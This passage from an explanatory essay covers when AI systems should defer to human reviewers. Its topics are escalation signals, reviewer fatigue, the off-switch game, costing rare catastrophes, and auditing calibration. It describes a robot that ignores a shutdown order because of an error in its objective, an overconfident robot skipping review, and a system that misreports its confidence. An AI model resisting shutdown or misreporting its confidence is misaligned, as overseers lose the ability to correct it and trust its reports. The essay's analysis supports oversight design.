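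Yu and colleagues also work out that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the escalated cases. With the trained predictor, that meant being right on about 93% of them. If a team escalates many easy cases, its reviewers must be very accurate to improve on the system, because it was already mostly right about those cases.

### Does disagreement show that review would help?

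Review helps when the system is wrong and the reviewer is right. Semantic entropy can give evidence about the system's mistakes but no direct information about the reviewer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how much this gap matters. They sampled ten answers per question from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and escalated to one with 12 billion as the reviewer.

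On 250 school mathematics problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.871, but its AUC for predicting whether escalating to the large model would fix the answer was 0.734. It was still useful for choosing which questions to escalate. Escalating the 56% with the highest entropy gave 52.8% correct answers, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. Using the large model for every question gave 48.4%, because it sometimes got questions wrong that the small model had answered correctly.

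Semantic entropy gave a similar result on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did about as well. Over two runs, semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.830 and 0.867, and the rule had AUCs of 0.839 and 0.830. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend testing every escalation signal against a simple estimate of difficulty like this one.

In a preliminary test on obscure people and places, 72% of the questions were ones that neither model could answer correctly. Escalating such questions takes the reviewer's time without correcting anything, even if the sampled answers disagree widely. The same would happen if a moderation system sent posts in Tamil to someone who reads only English.

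With ten samples per question, the whole procedure cost 16.7 units, compared with 12 for using the large model every time. Reducing the number of samples to five brought the cost below 12 with almost no loss of accuracy. The cost of sampling matters less when the reviewer is a person, whose time costs far more than a few extra samples.

### Tired reviewers

The calculations so far treat each case separately, but reviewers have limited attention, so reviewing a case that looks worthwhile by itself may make the other reviews worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual number is about 50.

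This effect adds to the cost of a review. Suppose someone reviews 50 cases a day with 97% accuracy, and one more case would lower their accuracy on each of the others by 0.05 percentage points. If each error costs 50, the extra case adds an expected cost of 50 × 0.0005 × 50 = 1.25 from mistakes on the other cases. The review therefore costs 2.25 instead of 1, and the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.95 to 0.925. The threshold should fall further as the reviewer tires during the day.

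*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect for a coding agent, using 125 proposed actions chosen to be hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying to a trial server. A language model scored the risk of each action. Letting an unsafe action run without review carried a penalty of 50 if it should never have run and 5 if it only needed approval. A needless review carried a penalty of 1. With a reviewer who never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost every action to the reviewer.

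Turan then assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to some number of cases, after which the reviewer's reliability drops by 2 percentage points per case to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how many dangerous actions went ahead because either the system or the tired reviewer allowed them.

| Cases before fatigue sets in | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that went ahead at the best share | Dangerous actions that went ahead if the reviewer saw everything |
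|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three simulations, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing about two thirds. The percentages are high because the risk scorer was weak and the set of actions was deliberately hard. As Turan acknowledges, the general pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has yet measured that curve for people who review AI agents, and one that fell more gently could make full review the best policy.

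Zhang and colleagues' program, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has already seen and learns when to pass on the next one, within a set budget. In their simulations, reviewers improve over the first few cases and then decline. One goes from 90% accuracy to 100% and then down towards 70%. A hard case that is worth escalating in the morning may be better left to the AI system by evening. On all four sets of images, FALCON beat methods that assume reviewers' accuracy is constant. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the simulated reviewers tired in the way it was designed to handle. The simulation also has no breaks, although a rest might well be the easiest way to restore a reviewer's accuracy.

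If the number of reviews is fixed, the developer doesn't need a threshold. Yu and colleagues show that the best policy is to rank cases by the expected benefit of review and work down the list until the reviews run out or no remaining case is expected to benefit. The proof assumes the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, so it needs adjusting for fatigue.

### The off-switch game

A developer can write the review rule into the system, but a capable agent might have its own reasons to accept or avoid review. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied those reasons in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know how good or bad an action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

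Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A rational person who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 9, which is 5 more than the robot's best choice without the person. That difference is the EVPI, with the person's decision supplying the perfect information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. Their general formula gives the same figure:

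$$\Delta=\min\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\}=\min\{9,5\}=5$$

Here $U$ is the value of the action. Waiting gains the 9 from good actions compared with switching off, and avoids the expected harm of 5 compared with acting at once. The value of oversight is the smaller number, 5, because without the person the robot would have picked the better of its two other options. As long as oversight has positive value, a robot that reasons this way has no motive to disable its off switch.

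Oversight is worth less if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $9-14e$ and oversight is worth $5-14e$. With 10% errors, oversight is worth 3.6. Above about 36%, the robot acting alone has the higher expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

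A more realistic model of a person's mistakes makes them less likely when more is at stake. The person might wrongly stop the good action about a quarter of the time but almost never allow the bad one. Oversight would still be worth about 2.5, because the more harmful mistakes are the rare ones.

Overconfidence in the robot does more damage. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance of harm when the true chance is 10%, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that oversight is worth −0.02, so it acts at once, but the true value is 4.3. A completely certain robot calculates no benefit from waiting even for a perfect reviewer, and it prefers to act if it expects the reviewer to make any mistakes. An underconfident robot is safe but nearly useless because it keeps stopping to ask.

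Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a robot's off switch shouldn't depend on the robot's uncertainty, because people need the switch most when the robot's programming contains an error. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its description of what the person wants. A robot with this error ignores the order to shut down because it calculates that carrying on is better, and the expected result is negative whatever the person does. If the developer programs the robot to obey the order whatever it calculates, the person can secure an expected value of 0.9. This protection depends only on one small piece of code that a developer can check, and on the robot having to pass through a point where the person can give the order.

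The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

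| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. The user's best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average payoff rises to 7/4. So even a perfectly rational user can do worse by reviewing everything.

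Telling the user which code it is solves this. The user can then decide every time and allow only the matching combinations, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can safely have the final say whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. They also find that passing on only some of it can make the assistant defer less. A review is therefore much less useful when the approval request contains only "Run this script?"

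### Rare catastrophes are hard to price

The strongest objection to a cost-based threshold is that it depends most on the numbers people know least about. Suppose an agent's action has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying a company's only copy of its records, and estimates of the damage range from 10,000 to 10 million times the cost of a review. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 100 times the cost of a review. Whether the rule calls for a review therefore depends on which damage estimate the developer uses, and the one in 100,000 figure is probably a guess as well.

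A supporter of the decision view can answer that every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a mistake is than a review. A company that lets its system act alone at 98% confidence or above treats a mistake as 50 times as bad as a review, even if nobody has said so. Stating that figure at least lets people challenge it. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers an entropy threshold, but stating the figure doesn't make it more accurate.

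Another option is to set a target for reliability and find the policy that meets it with the least human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *READY or Not*, testing 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records and checking each policy on cases they had held back. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

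A reliability target counts all errors equally, so nobody has to estimate how bad each one is, but it handles catastrophes poorly. The framework therefore also allows a limit on the average loss in the worst cases. That limit requires someone to measure the losses, and test data rarely contain the worst ones. If no catastrophe occurs in 750 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

It is safer to have a person review every action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the last backup or sending a large payment, however confident the system is. To apply this rule, the developer needs to know only that an action is irreversible, which is usually much easier to establish than how much harm a mistake would do. Some of the reviews will be unnecessary. The list of such actions has to be short, or the reviewer will be tired by the time a dangerous one comes up.

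Yu and colleagues use a similar rule for unfamiliar conditions. If the day's measurements differ too much from the training data, their system raises its estimated risk to at least 50%. With their costs and a perfect reviewer, that always triggers a review. When they moved the classifier to ten other rivers, where it was wrong 34% to 83% of the time, the rule triggered a review every day. With a perfect reviewer, that policy had the lowest cost on eight of the ten rivers. Review also limits the expected cost of a case, however bad the classifier is. With a reviewer who is 95% accurate, the limit is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.

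### Harm to people other than the user

Bachar and colleagues price a moderation error at about 85 cents, based on the customers the business would lose. This leaves out the harm to the person a hateful post attacks. If that harm were valued at $20, the system's threshold for acting without human review would rise from 36% to 97%, with the same model and the same posts.

The decision view can count losses to anyone, not only to the user or the company. In the earlier example of a user who may have influenza and plans to visit a newborn, the loss of 20 falls mostly on the baby. Semantic entropy can't account for this, because it doesn't depend on who would suffer from a mistake. But the objection still matters in practice, since the company that pays for the reviews usually also sets the values of the losses, and it saves money by leaving out other people's. A regulator or the people affected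 would have to set those values, or at least be able to see them.

Reviewers may disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real reviewers also differ in how much risk they accept. If they disagree about how bad an outcome would be, more data on how often it happens won't settle the disagreement, and a fixed rule may be easier to agree on than a number.

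### Checking the system's own estimate

Both the entropy threshold and the cost rule usually rely on the system's own output to determine whether a person checks its work. Most models' confidence doesn't match their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because its errors offset each other, with confidence up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. A system might also misreport its confidence, for instance if its training rewarded finishing tasks without interruption.

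An estimate from outside the system can help. A predictor trained on recorded errors can correct for a model's regular overconfidence, though the one Bachar and colleagues built still takes the model's probabilities and stated confidence as inputs. Yu and colleagues' check for unfamiliar conditions is more independent because it uses only the river and weather measurements, but it can't detect failures on cases that look ordinary.

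Random audits can reveal when a system is less accurate than it reports. After the system has acted, a separate program randomly picks a small share of the cases that the system handled alone, regardless of the system's confidence, and a person reviews them. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month alone and reports that 99% are right. An audit of 300 would find about 3 errors if that were true, and about 15 if the true accuracy were 95%. A developer who investigates whenever an audit finds 7 or more errors would miss the lower accuracy less than 1% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the accuracy really were 99%.

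Reviewers' accuracy also needs to be measured. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating it from checked decisions, since the threshold depends on it. Mixing some cases with known answers into reviewers' work at different times of day would also show how quickly they tire, a measurement that Turan's model lacks.

Audits are much worse at catching rare disasters. An audit of 300 cases has only a 3% chance of including an error that happens once in 10,000 cases, and it would find the error only after the harm was done. Irreversible actions therefore need review beforehand, even in a system that passes every audit. The audits and the fixed reviews take up the same people's time, so a developer should count both towards the reviewers' workload before setting the threshold for reviewing everything else.
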